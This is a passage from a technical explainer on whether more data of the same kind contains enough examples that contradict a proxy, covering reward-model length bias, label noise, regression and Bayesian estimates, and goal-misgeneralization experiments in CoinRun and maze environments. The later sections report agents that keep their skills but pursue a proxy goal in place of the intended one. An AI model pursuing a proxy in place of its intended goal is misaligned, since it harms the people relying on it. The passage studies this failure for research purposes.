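*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) repeats the figure of 1,521 and also reports 613 and 886 similar pairs in the validation and test sets. The total is 3,020, so the standard training set, which is almost twice as large as Sagawa's, should contain around 2,900, nearly double Sagawa's count and about the same share of the data.

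The shares in the table are all fractions of the whole dataset, which is the right denominator for calculating the effect on average loss. But a proxy may apply to only a few examples. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap proxy and 261 that contradict it, so the proxy applies to only 0.6% of MNLI and is wrong in 11% of those cases. The two shares are closer for blond men, who are 0.85% of all images and 2.0% of the images of men. A claim that exceptions are "extremely rare" could refer to either share, so readers should check which denominator it uses.

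### Preference pairs and web-scale data

For proxy A, the company wants to know how often the shorter of two answers wins in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Most published measurements instead give the average length of winning and losing answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that winners are generally longer across 14 commonly used preference datasets. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds the same in comparisons of answers to clinical questions. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), however, finds no discernible difference in length between winners and losers in its rankings.

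The average length difference between winning and losing answers doesn't show how often the shorter answer wins. Suppose the winners in two datasets are 10 words longer on average. In the first, every winner is exactly 10 words longer, so the shorter answer never wins. In the second, the winner is 100 words longer in 55% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest, so the shorter answer wins 45% of the time. Only the second dataset contains evidence against proxy A, and it contains a great deal.

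Some indirect evidence suggests that the shorter answer wins a large share of comparisons in at least one widely used dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses hh-rlhf, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The winning answers are slightly longer on average, but length alone does not distinguish them well from the losing ones. If the shorter answer won only 2% of the time, length would distinguish them almost perfectly, so the true share must be far higher. Anyone with the dataset can calculate it by comparing the word counts of the two answers in each pair.

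Even then, a pair in which the shorter answer won counts against proxy A only if that answer is also better, and the company can't tell that from a word count. Length is also sometimes part of the goal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that some users ask for detailed answers, and that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a vague one. The company should therefore count only pairs whose quality it can check independently, such as pairs of answers to mathematics questions with known solutions, and leave out pairs where the user asked for a particular length.

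None of the counts in the table comes from a web-scale dataset of text or captioned images. Such datasets rarely have attribute labels, and their share of decorrelating examples could differ greatly from the share in benchmarks, where researchers or crowd workers made many of the examples to specification. Someone who claims that a web-scale dataset "must contain" enough exceptions to a proxy should be able to provide a count.

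A random sample is the simplest way to estimate the share of exceptions, but it has to be huge when exceptions are rare. If a sample contains k exceptions, the standard error of the estimated share is roughly 1/√k of its value. To know the share to within about 20% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 100 exceptions. At QQP's share of 0.068%, the developer would have to read around 140,000 pairs to find that many. A sample of 1,000 would contain no exceptions about half the time.

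A less laborious approach is to run a written rule or a classifier over the whole collection and check a sample of what it flags. Suppose it flags 10,000 documents out of a billion, and 60% of the ones the developer checks are genuine exceptions. The collection then contains about 6,000 exceptions of the kind the rule can detect. To estimate how many it missed, the developer has to sample the unflagged documents. If they read 3,000 and find no exceptions, the rule of three still allows a share of up to 1 in 1,000, or about a million missed exceptions. This method therefore gives a good lower limit, which is enough to show that exceptions exist in useful numbers, but it gives almost no upper limit, so a low count doesn't prove that they are scarce.

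### Duplicates and near-identical cases

A raw count treats every example as separate evidence. If a popular web page contradicts a proxy and 200 sites copy it, a program counts 201 exceptions, but a model can fit all of them by memorizing one text. Similarly, if a photo collection contains several portraits of each celebrity, 1,387 pictures of blond men show fewer than 1,387 men, and a model could learn to recognize some of the faces.

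To remove exact copies, the developer converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and keeps one copy of each result. Ordinary examples have duplicates too, so N will also fall, and the share of exceptions could go up or down. But the number of distinct exceptions can't exceed the raw count.

Near-identical cases are harder to handle, because the developer has to decide which differences matter. McCoy's 133 negation pairs are all different sentences, but setting them aside as a single pattern leaves only 128 of the 261 exceptions, or 0.033% of MNLI. Some of the remaining 128 are good evidence against word overlap. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which a model can only get right by using word order.

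Artificial data can contain far more examples than patterns. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 types of template and added them to MNLI to counter its proxies. The added pairs equal about 8% of the original training set, but they represent only 30 kinds of case, half of which agree with the proxies. A developer who reports a count of examples should also report the number of distinct patterns, even if the grouping is rough.

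### Wrong labels

Suppose a dataset has a million examples with two possible labels, and the proxy predicts a label for each. The proxy is wrong on 0.1% of the examples, which are the genuine exceptions, and 1% of the dataset's labels are wrong at random. Of the 1,000 exceptions, 990 have the right label. Of the 999,000 ordinary examples, 9,990 have the wrong label, and these look like exceptions because the label disagrees with the proxy. A developer who counts the disagreements therefore finds 10,980, and 91% of them are labeling errors.

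If e is the proportion of wrong labels, the fraction of apparent exceptions that are mistakes is:

(1 − s)e / [(1 − s)e + s(1 − e)]

When the error rate e equals the share of genuine exceptions s, half of the apparent exceptions are mistakes. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce that fraction, because it adds genuine and false exceptions in the same proportion. In the company's data, 2% of answers genuinely contradict proxy A. If graders press the wrong button 1% of the time, about a third of the apparent exceptions are mistakes.

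The goal still fits the labels better than the proxy does when there are random errors of this kind. In the dataset of a million, a model that follows the proxy disagrees with 10,980 labels, and one that follows the goal disagrees with the 10,000 wrong ones. The goal's advantage is 980 examples, compared with 1,000 if all the labels were right. In general, the advantage shrinks from s to s(1 − 2e). But a model that learns from the exceptions to the proxy will encounter about ten false ones for every genuine one.

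For a proxy that rarely applies, the calculation must use the share of exceptions among the examples where it does apply. In MNLI, a wrong label can create a false exception to the word-overlap proxy only in the 2,419 pairs with full overlap. If 1% of labels are wrong, around 22 of the 261 apparent exceptions would be mistakes, far fewer than one would expect from the overall share of 0.066%.

McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowd workers gave the same answer as MNLI's own label 92% of the time. The other 8% includes the workers' mistakes as well as wrong labels in the dataset, so it is at best a rough guide to the dataset's error rate. If 8% of the full-overlap pairs had wrong labels, about 187 of the 261 exceptions would be mistakes. This seems too many, because the 133 negation pairs include cases like "I don't care" and "I care", which are hard to mislabel. If all 133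 pairs are genuine exceptions, at most 128 are mistakes, an error rate of about 6%.

Exceptions can also be harder to label than ordinary examples. McCoy and colleagues asked people to judge sentence pairs from HANS, their test set for the word-overlap proxies. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time, even after the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 for failing simple control questions, such as whether a sentence implies itself. Three linguists averaged 97%. If MNLI's labels had the linguists' 3% error rate, about 67 of its 261 apparent exceptions (one in four) would be mislabeled ordinary examples, because ordinary examples are far more common.

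Error rates may differ between groups, as Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note for real datasets, and a single figure for the whole dataset would hide the difference. QQP's labels are also noisy, according to Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, so some of its 247 exceptions may be mislabeled paraphrases.

The best remedy is to have careful people recheck the apparent exceptions. If there are only a few hundred, as in MNLI and QQP, they can check all of them in a day or two. If there are 10,980, they can check a random sample of 200. In the example above, they would expect to find about 18 genuine exceptions, or 9%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The developer could then estimate that the dataset contains between 550 and 1,430 genuine, correctly labeled exceptions.

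## Calculate how much more data would be needed

After estimating the share s and the count sN, a developer can ask how large N must be before a learner selects the goal over the proxy. Nobody has a formula that answers this for a large neural network. For some simpler learners, a few lines of algebra answer it and show which quantities matter.

### Regression on two features

Suppose each example has a goal feature g and a proxy feature p, each equal to +1 or −1. In the company's graded answers, g is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, while p is +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The learner predicts the grade y by fitting

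y = b_g g + b_p p + noise

with ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients b_g and b_p that give the smallest total squared error. The calculation assumes that:

- each feature is +1 in half of the examples
- the two features disagree in a share s of them
- the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere and is independent from one example to the next
- the learner has no initial preference for either feature.

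When the features agree, an example gives information only about the sum b_g + b_p. When they disagree, it gives information only about the difference b_g − b_p. The learner therefore estimates the sum from (1 − s)N examples, with variance σ²/((1 − s)N), and the difference from sN examples, with variance σ²/(sN). Adding the sum and the difference and halving the result gives b_g, so the variance of its estimate is:

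¼ [σ²/((1 − s)N) + σ²/(sN)] = σ²/(4s(1 − s)N)

The standard formula gives the same result. *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* (O'Brien, 2007) gives the variance of a coefficient as σ²/((1 − R²)Σx²). Σx² is the sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean, which is N for a balanced feature of +1s and −1s. R² is the fraction of the feature's variance that the other features predict. With only one other feature, R² equals r², the squared correlation between the two. The product of g and p is +1 in a share 1 − s of the examples and −1 in the rest, so r = (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. Therefore 1 − r² = 1 − (1 − 2s)² = 4s(1 − s).

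If the features were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/N. The dataset is therefore as informative about the goal's coefficient as a dataset of 4s(1 − s)N examples with unrelated features. We call 4s(1 − s)N the *effective sample size*. For small s, it is about 4sN, or four times the count. The table shows the effective sample size and the standard error of b_g for N = 100,000 and σ = 1.

| Share s | Correlation r | Count sN | Effective sample size | Standard error of b_g |
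|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 10,000 | 36,000 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1,000 | 3,960 | 0.016 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 100 | about 400 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 10 | about 40 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no unique estimate |

The N a developer needs depends on the standard error they will accept. A standard error of 0.1 requires an effective sample of 100, or about 25 decorrelating examples. If these make up 1% of the data, the developer needs roughly 2,500 examples in total, and if they make up 0.01%, 250,000. At the company's share of 2%, fewer than 1,300 graded answers would be enough. When s is zero, no N is large enough, because the learner can offset a change to b_g with a change to b_p and fit the data equally well.

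Statisticians have argued about this for decades under the name of multicollinearity, which means that the features in a regression predict each other. O'Brien discusses a textbook's claim that extra data doesn't help with multicollinearity if it is only "more of the same". He agrees that such data leaves the correlation unchanged, but says it still reduces the variance of the coefficients unless the correlation is perfect. Many researchers distrust a regression when the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), exceeds 10. With two balanced features, this happens once s falls below about 2.6%. O'Brien argues against such cut-offs. He compares two hypothetical cases, one with a factor of 40 and 1,585 observations, and the other with a factor of 1.25 and 100 observations. The coefficient is more than twice as large relative to its standard error in the first case, where the features also explain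 more of the outcome.

A better algorithm can't remove the need for decorrelating examples. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves, for a broad class of problems, that the number of minority-group examples limits how well any algorithm can do in the worst case, however many majority-group examples it has.

The regression can also give a precise but wrong answer if it leaves out a feature. For example, if negation determines the labels of the 133 negation pairs in MNLI and the regression has no feature for it, the learner will attribute part of negation's effect to the goal. More data of the same kind reduces the variance of that estimate but doesn't correct it.

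### A learner that starts out preferring the proxy

Real learners have inductive biases, which may favour the proxy from the start. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) cites earlier work finding that pre-trained language models tend to rely on the features easiest to extract from their internal activations. If the proxy is one of those features, the data has to overcome the preference for it.

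The calculation is easy for a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates it with each example. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the labels follow the goal and that they follow the proxy. Under either hypothesis, each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The learner initially favours the proxy by 100 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so they start at 2^100 (about 10^30) to 1. A learner could have this preference if it halves a rule's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, and the goal takes 100 more bits to describe than the proxy, or about 12 more characters of plain text.

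On an ordinary example, both hypotheses predict the same label with the same probability, so the odds don't change. On an example where the goal and the proxy disagree, a label that follows the goal has probability 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and 0.1 under the proxy hypothesis. The odds shift towards the goal by a factor of 9, which is log2(9) ≈ 3.17 bits. A wrong label shifts them back by the same amount. If the goal hypothesis is true, the average gain per decorrelating example (counting the mislabeled ones) is:

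0.9 × log2(9) − 0.1 × log2(9) = 0.8 × log2(9) ≈ 2.5 bits

The learner therefore needs about 40 of these examples (100/2.54) to reach even odds. This takes about 400,000 examples in total at a share of 0.01%, and 2,000 at the company's share of 2%.

These are averages, and an unlucky dataset could contain too few exceptions or too many wrong labels. With exactly 40 exceptions, the learner ends up favouring the goal about 63% of the time. To make this 95% likely, the developer would need about 55 exceptions on average, or 550,000 examples if 0.01% of examples are exceptions. Raising the odds in favour of the goal from even to 1,000 to 1 takes only 10 more bits, or about four more exceptions.

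The quality of the labels makes a large difference:

| Labels that are right | Average bits per exception | Exceptions needed for 100 bits | N at s = 1% | N at s = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.50 | 16 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 90% | 2.54 | 40 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 127 | 12,700 | 1.3 million |
| 60% | 0.12 | 855 | 85,500 | 8.6 million |

Raising the share of correct labels from 75% to 90% cuts the required data by about two thirds, so carefully relabeling the existing exceptions may take less work than collecting more. With perfect labels, a single exception would be enough, because it would have zero probability under the proxy hypothesis.

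The regression learner needs fewer exceptions because it has no initial preference. If labels are right 90% of the time, the goal's true coefficient is 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Ten exceptions give a standard error of 0.6/√40, or about 0.09, which is small enough to distinguish a coefficient of 0.8 from zero.

The Bayesian calculation supports the view that large datasets contain enough exceptions, since 40 of them can overturn odds of 10^30 to 1. But it seems to underestimate how many exceptions neural networks need. At 2.5 bits each, the 261 exceptions in MNLI would provide about 650 bits against the word-overlap proxy, yet the models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI still mostly followed it. This may be partly because many of these exceptions still fit a narrower proxy, but even the 72 that contradict the rule about unbroken strings would provide about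 180 bits. Either the networks' initial preference was much stronger than 100 bits, or they learn less from each exception than a Bayesian learner would.

### When the goal is harder to detect than the proxy

Both calculations assume that the learner can detect the feature that the goal depends on in every example, but often it can't. A cow in a photograph may be blurred while the grass behind it is obvious, and it is much harder to judge whether an answer is correct than whether it is long.

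Suppose a learner has to predict a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its goal feature is a noisy signal that matches the label 90% of the time. The proxy matches it 95% of the time, so s is 5%. Given the label, the two signals err independently. A million examples then divide as follows:

| Goal signal | Proxy | Expected examples |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855,000 |
| right | wrong | 45,000 |
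| wrong | right | 95,000 |
| wrong | wrong | 5,000 |

The signals disagree in 140,000 examples, and the proxy is right in 95,000 of those, or 68%. A learner trained to maximize accuracy should follow the proxy whenever the signals disagree.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for every combination. The log-odds of the label being +1 are ln(0.9/0.1) × g + ln(0.95/0.05) × p, or ln 9 × g + ln 19 × p. The goal signal's weight is 2.20 and the proxy's is 2.94, so the prediction follows the proxy whenever the two disagree. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives a proxy weight of the same form, ln((1 − s)/s), for the best predictor that uses only the proxy.

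This predictor's accuracy is 0% on the minority groups, the 50,000 examples where the proxy misleads. It gives the proxy more weight than the goal signal, so it predicts the wrong label even when the goal signal is right. Its accuracy would still be 0% with a billion examples, because more data brings a learner closer to the best predictor for the training distribution, and here that predictor uses the proxy.

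Changing the proportions changes the best predictor. If the developer makes the groups equal, the proxy is right half the time and its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The learner then uses only the goal signal and is right 90% of the time, including when the proxy is wrong. But its accuracy on the original distribution falls from 95% to 90%, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary test score would think the model had gotten worse.

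In this setting, the best predictor follows the proxy whenever the goal signal's error rate is higher than the share s. For the best predictor to follow the goal signal instead, that signal must be more than 99% accurate when s is 1%, and more than 99.99% accurate when s is 0.01%. This condition doesn't depend on the number of examples. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reaches a similar condition for the internal features that a model learns. In its theoretical setting, average-loss training is guaranteed to produce features that support good predictions without the proxy only when the goal feature is less noisy than the proxy.

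This weakens the argument that a million grades must contain enough exceptions to teach the company's model, because that argument assumed a model could follow the goal without making mistakes. Suppose the company's reward model can judge correctness from the text with 90% accuracy, while length predicts the grade 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the best predictor follows length and gets all 20,000 exceptions wrong.

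The figure of 0% depends on every example being equally hard to read. Suppose the goal signal is 99% accurate in half of the examples and 81% accurate in the other half, and the learner can tell which half an example belongs to. The average is still 90%. In the clear half, the goal signal's weight is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, which exceeds the proxy's 2.94, so the predictor is right in 99% of the cases where the proxy misleads. In the unclear half, it is right in none of them, so its overall accuracy in such cases is about 50%. This seems closer to what a developer should expect from real photographs or answers, with the proxy deciding the difficult cases.

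More data of the same kind can still help if the noise comes from the learner's limited skill. A network that has seen more answers may judge correctness better, and once its error rate drops below s, the best use of its features favours the goal. If the noise is in the input, as with a blurred photograph, more data won't reduce it.

Random label errors only slow learning. If the learner's inputs show the goal perfectly, the best predictor still ignores the proxy. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports results consistent with this. Adding label noise pushed the classifier towards the proxy and raised the error much more on minority groups than on majority groups, but more data reduced the error on every group.

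The training data doesn't identify which signal is the goal. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes this point with a linear model whose goal and proxy features both have a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the label. A learner that sees only the training distribution has no basis for treating the two features differently. The developers know that one feature will fail later, and they have to supply that knowledge through their choice of data or training method.

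Removing the proxy from the input does not always help either. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a linear example in which removing it lowers the error for some groups and raises it for others.

A developer can estimate whether the goal signal is accurate enough by training a model on a small set with groups of equal size and testing it on new examples balanced the same way. If its accuracy is well above 1 − s, the model can lower its average loss by using the goal where it conflicts with the proxy. If its accuracy is well below 1 − s, more data of the same kind probably won't fix the problem unless it also makes the model better at detecting the goal. The model would probably be more accurate with more training data than this small set provides, so a result close to 1 − s is inconclusive.

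### What these learners omit about neural networks

The simple learners go straight to the best fit for their data, while a network approaches it gradually and may stop before reaching it. Qiu and colleagues calculate how much a proxy slows the network down. Suppose the network has already learned the proxy and predicts with confidence 1 − s that the label matches it, where s is the share of exceptions in the data. The remaining error, which drives further learning, is s on ordinary examples and 1 − s on exceptions, so the average is (1 − s) × s + s × (1 − s) = 2s(1 − s). Without a proxy, an untrained network would give each label a probability of one half, and the error would be ½. The ratio of the two errors is 4s(1 − s), the same factor as in the regression. When exceptions make up 1% of the data, the training signal for the goal is about 4% as strong as it would be without the proxy.

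This result concerns training time, whereas the regression formula concerns the amount of data. It also relies on simplifying assumptions about how networks learn, such as that one part of the network has fully learned the proxy while the rest is still close to zero. But Qiu and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data in which both features were logical functions of a string of +1s and −1s. With a constant supply of fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the goal perfectly even when only 1% of the examples were exceptions. Making exceptions rarer had little effect on training time up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. On datasets of limited size, slower learning of the goal was associated with worse final performance.

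Similar delays occur in even simpler learners. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) describes a toy problem that a linear model can solve perfectly and in which a proxy fails on a small share of the examples. The model's accuracy tended to stall for a while at the level the proxy alone could achieve, and took longer to improve when the exceptions were rarer. A developer who buys more data but doesn't train for longer may therefore see no benefit.

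A network can also learn the goal without dropping the proxy. Qiu and colleagues found that when exceptions were rare, the part of the network that computed the proxy stayed strong even after the network had learned the goal. Their formula for the loss suggests why. Suppose 1% of the examples are exceptions, and the goal feature adds 5 to the log-odds of the right answer. The loss is then lowest when the proxy adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of whichever answer it favors. The network is 99.9% confident on ordinary examples and about 94% confident on exceptions, and it gets all the exceptions right. But if the goal feature added only 2 in some new situation, the proxy would decide the answer whenever the two conflicted.

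Unlike the simple learners, networks may memorize the exceptions. They also build their own features during training instead of receiving g and p as inputs, and nobody knows how to measure a network's initial preference in bits. The calculated N is therefore best treated as a rough minimum. If the company's budget falls well short of N, more data of the same kind is unlikely to be enough, but exceeding N doesn't guarantee success.

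### Learning curves for small groups

Researchers have also measured how a model's error on a group changes with the amount of data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, trained models on subsets of five datasets, varying both the number of examples from each group and the total. They fitted the results with this formula:

loss on group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² n^(−q_g) + δ_g

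Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. (σ_g and p_g are unrelated to the noise and the proxy feature in the regression.) The n_g term shrinks with more data from the group itself, and the n term shrinks with more data from any group. δ_g is the part of the loss that more data doesn't reduce.

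More data of the same kind multiplies n_g and n by the same factor, and the exponents determine how large that factor must be. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a picture shows something that moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. For animals, p_g was 0.47 and the other terms were close to zero, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.47), or about 4.4 times as much data. In a collection of skin images, the error was the rate at which the model ranks a benign image as more suspicious than a malignant one. The exponent for patients aged 55 or over was 0.20, so halving their error takes about 32 times as much data.

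The fits are too unstable for confident predictions. For a model predicting readers' ratings from their book reviews, Rolf and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.41 stars for history books. For fantasy books they estimated a floor of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72, and an exponent of 0.02. With such a small exponent, halving the part of the loss it applies to would take about 10^15 times as much data, so in practice that part is also a floor.

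Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a small pilot sample can guide a larger collection. They fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews of each genre and used it to choose the mix for a new dataset. On average, the worse-off genre had a lower error with this mix than with equal shares or the population's proportions. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% when the new dataset had 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% when it had 40,000. They advise particular caution when the new dataset is much larger than the pilot.

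More data occasionally made the results worse. Of the 16,965 skin images in one training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign cases. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the model did slightly better on images from the other studies. The probability that it ranked a malignant image above a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

More examples from a group may not improve a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some training and trained them further on sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They did this for many attributes in four collections of images and text. In chest X-rays, the accuracy for older patients was the same whether the additional training used only their images or none of them. In skin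 images, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. They also tried power-law formulas like Rolf's, but found them too unstable and used straight lines instead.

They explain the differences by how far apart the groups are in the model's internal representation. If the model represents two groups almost identically, examples from one teach it what it needs for the other. They prove a version of this for models where only the last layer is retrained, and find a correlation between separation and sensitivity in their experiments. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training nor the model's initial error on it consistently predicted the effect. A developer with a pre-trained model could therefore measure the separation before paying for examples from a particular group.

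Most of the groups in these studies are not exceptions to a proxy. Animals and vehicles, for instance, each include things that move by air and things that move by land, so a model can do well on both groups without resolving a conflict between two rules. Rolf's formula also assumes that the floor doesn't depend on the group's share of the data. But with the noisy goal signal, the lowest error the learner can reach where the proxy misleads is 100% when those cases are 5% of the data and 10% when the groups are equal in size. A developer who applied the exponent for animals to short correct answers could be badly wrong.

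The developer can measure the right curve by keeping s fixed and varying N. Suppose it has 100,000 graded answers, 2,000 of which contradict the preference for length. It trains on random subsets of 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 answers and on the full set, then tests each model on new exceptions. If the error rates are 60%, 45%, 34% and 25%, each doubling cuts the error rate by about a quarter. At that pace, reaching 5% would take between five and six more doublings, or nearly 5 million answers in total. If the error rates are instead 98%, 97%, 97% and 97%, the developer has no evidence that more of the same data would help, although a threshold like the one in Qiu's experiments could still lie beyond 100,000 answers.

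## What reinforcement learning agents do with rare contradicting levels

Researchers who train agents in computer-generated levels can set the share s of levels that contradict the proxy, generate as many levels as they like, and test the agent where the goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. A company that collects graded answers can't easily vary this share to see its effect. The agents are small and the tasks are simple games and mazes, but these experiments directly test whether more data from the same source can lead an agent to pursue the goal instead of the proxy.

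### Coins and cheese in random places

The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the end of the level, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it as its example of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. With random coins in just 2% of levels, the agents were much less likely to run past the coin in tests, and higher shares helped further. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, so 2% is about 2,000. Not all of these counted against running right, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies in the agent's path. The researchers therefore calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents that always had the coin at the end in training missed it less often than that, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

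The CoinRun experiment supports the claim that a small share of contradicting levels can be enough to separate the intended goal from its proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a 2% share as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is slightly stronger than the original paper's "greatly improved". They also point out that 2% was the smallest positive share tested, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at 0.2% or 0.02%.

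The results in a maze were less encouraging. The agent was a mouse that had to find a piece of cheese, and when the cheese was always in the upper right corner, it learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

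Exceptions to "go to the corner" were common in this experiment. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell of a two-by-two region in the upper right, it is outside the corner cell in three levels out of four. But a mouse can get the cheese in all of these levels by going to the upper right and taking the cheese once it is close. No training level contradicts this broader proxy, and neither would a million more from the same generator. A developer who counted only exceptions to "go to the corner" would find them in 75% of levels and wrongly conclude that the data strongly favours the goal.

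### What training can guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments with much smaller shares of distinguishing levels and proved two theorems about what training can guarantee. Theorem 1 includes the earlier result that ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if that share is no larger than ε, the optimizer's tolerance. It also shows that if a proportion β of the levels in deployment are C-distinguishing, such a policy loses more than βC there. With β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.5 out of a possible 1 in deployment, after losing at most s in training.

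The settings of the maze experiments show roughly how small ε has to be. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and this reward shrinks by 0.1% with each step it takes. One unnecessary step in every maze therefore reduces its average reward by about 0.001. Ignoring the cheese in every distinguishing level reduces it by at most s, the share of such levels. If s is 0.1%, following the proxy loses no more reward than one wasted step per maze. If s is 1%, the loss is at most that of about 10 wasted steps per maze, and if s is 10%, about 105.

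The number of training levels doesn't appear in Theorem 1. In this framework, more levels from the same distribution can only help by reducing ε, for instance because the agent trains for longer.

The theorem doesn't cover shares larger than ε, but some misbehaviour is still possible there. Suppose following the proxy loses at least C in each distinguishing level, and a policy follows it in a fraction f of those levels. Its average loss is then at least f × s × C, which can be within the tolerance if f is at most ε/(sC). With s = 10%, C = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the policy could follow the proxy in up to 20% of the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar when they tested mice in 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Mice that had trained with more distinguishing levels generally reached the cheese in more of the copies, but some still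 did badly when the cheese was in certain places.

Friedl and colleagues prove that when no training levels contradict the proxy, even perfect training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong objective.

Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy is trained to minimize its regret on those levels. If training comes within ε of the lowest possible regret, the policy's return in deployment is within ε of the best, whatever mixture of levels it encounters.

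The proof uses the fact that the adversary could have picked the deployment mixture, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its regret against the adversary. Its regret against the adversary is at most ε above the lowest achievable, which is zero because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly. The share s doesn't affect this bound, since the adversary can pick a level however rarely the original generator produces it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies of this kind come within ε of the best return on every possible mixture.

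### Three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid to compare the two objectives in practice. Walls filled about a quarter of the cells, and the mouse had up to 128 steps in each level.

| Maze | Goal | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | about 10% |
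| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish in separate places | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Ordinary training used domain randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed distribution in every round. Each mouse was then tested on 256 distinguishing levels.

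A mouse could also have failed these tests by being bad at mazes. To rule this out, the researchers measured how well the mice did in ordinary levels and how well they achieved the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. The mice that rarely got the cheese in distinguishing levels did well on both measures, so they had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the proxy.

The shares in the table are slightly too high, because some levels from the "distinguishing" generator don't separate the goal from the proxy. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of these levels.

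The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, possibly because some proxies are easier to learn and because following the proxy loses more reward in some distinguishing levels than in others. Going to the corner may be easier to learn than going to the dish, because the corner is always in the same place, whereas the mouse has to find the dish in each new maze. In Keys and Chests, a mouse that makes a 20-step detour to collect spare keys still opens the chests afterwards, unless it runs out of time. The delay reduces the value of each later chest by only about 2%, so a distinguishing level may only weakly discourage collecting keys.

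### Seven and a half times as much experience

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested whether more experience from the same distribution would help in the Cheese on a Dish maze. They extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. Each round of training collected 32,768 steps from 256 new levels, and the mouse learned from them in five passes. A longer run therefore gave the mouse more data from the same source, with little opportunity to memorize individual levels.

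When contradicting levels made up 0.1% of training levels, the mouse gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, the extra training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, ordinary training hadn't reduced goal misgeneralization as much as most of the regret-based methods had within 200 million.

The paper gives shares, but approximate counts can be calculated from its settings. A run of 200 million steps uses about 1.56 million levels, and a run of 1,500 million steps uses about 11.7 million.

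| Share s | Distinguishing levels in 200 million steps | Distinguishing levels in 1,500 million steps | Result of ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,600 | 117,000 | Learned the goal in the short run |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 11,700 | Followed the proxy in the short run, learned the goal in the long one |
| 0.01% | 156 | 1,170 | Still often followed the proxy after the long run |
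| 0.001% | 16 | 117 | Still often followed the proxy after the long run |

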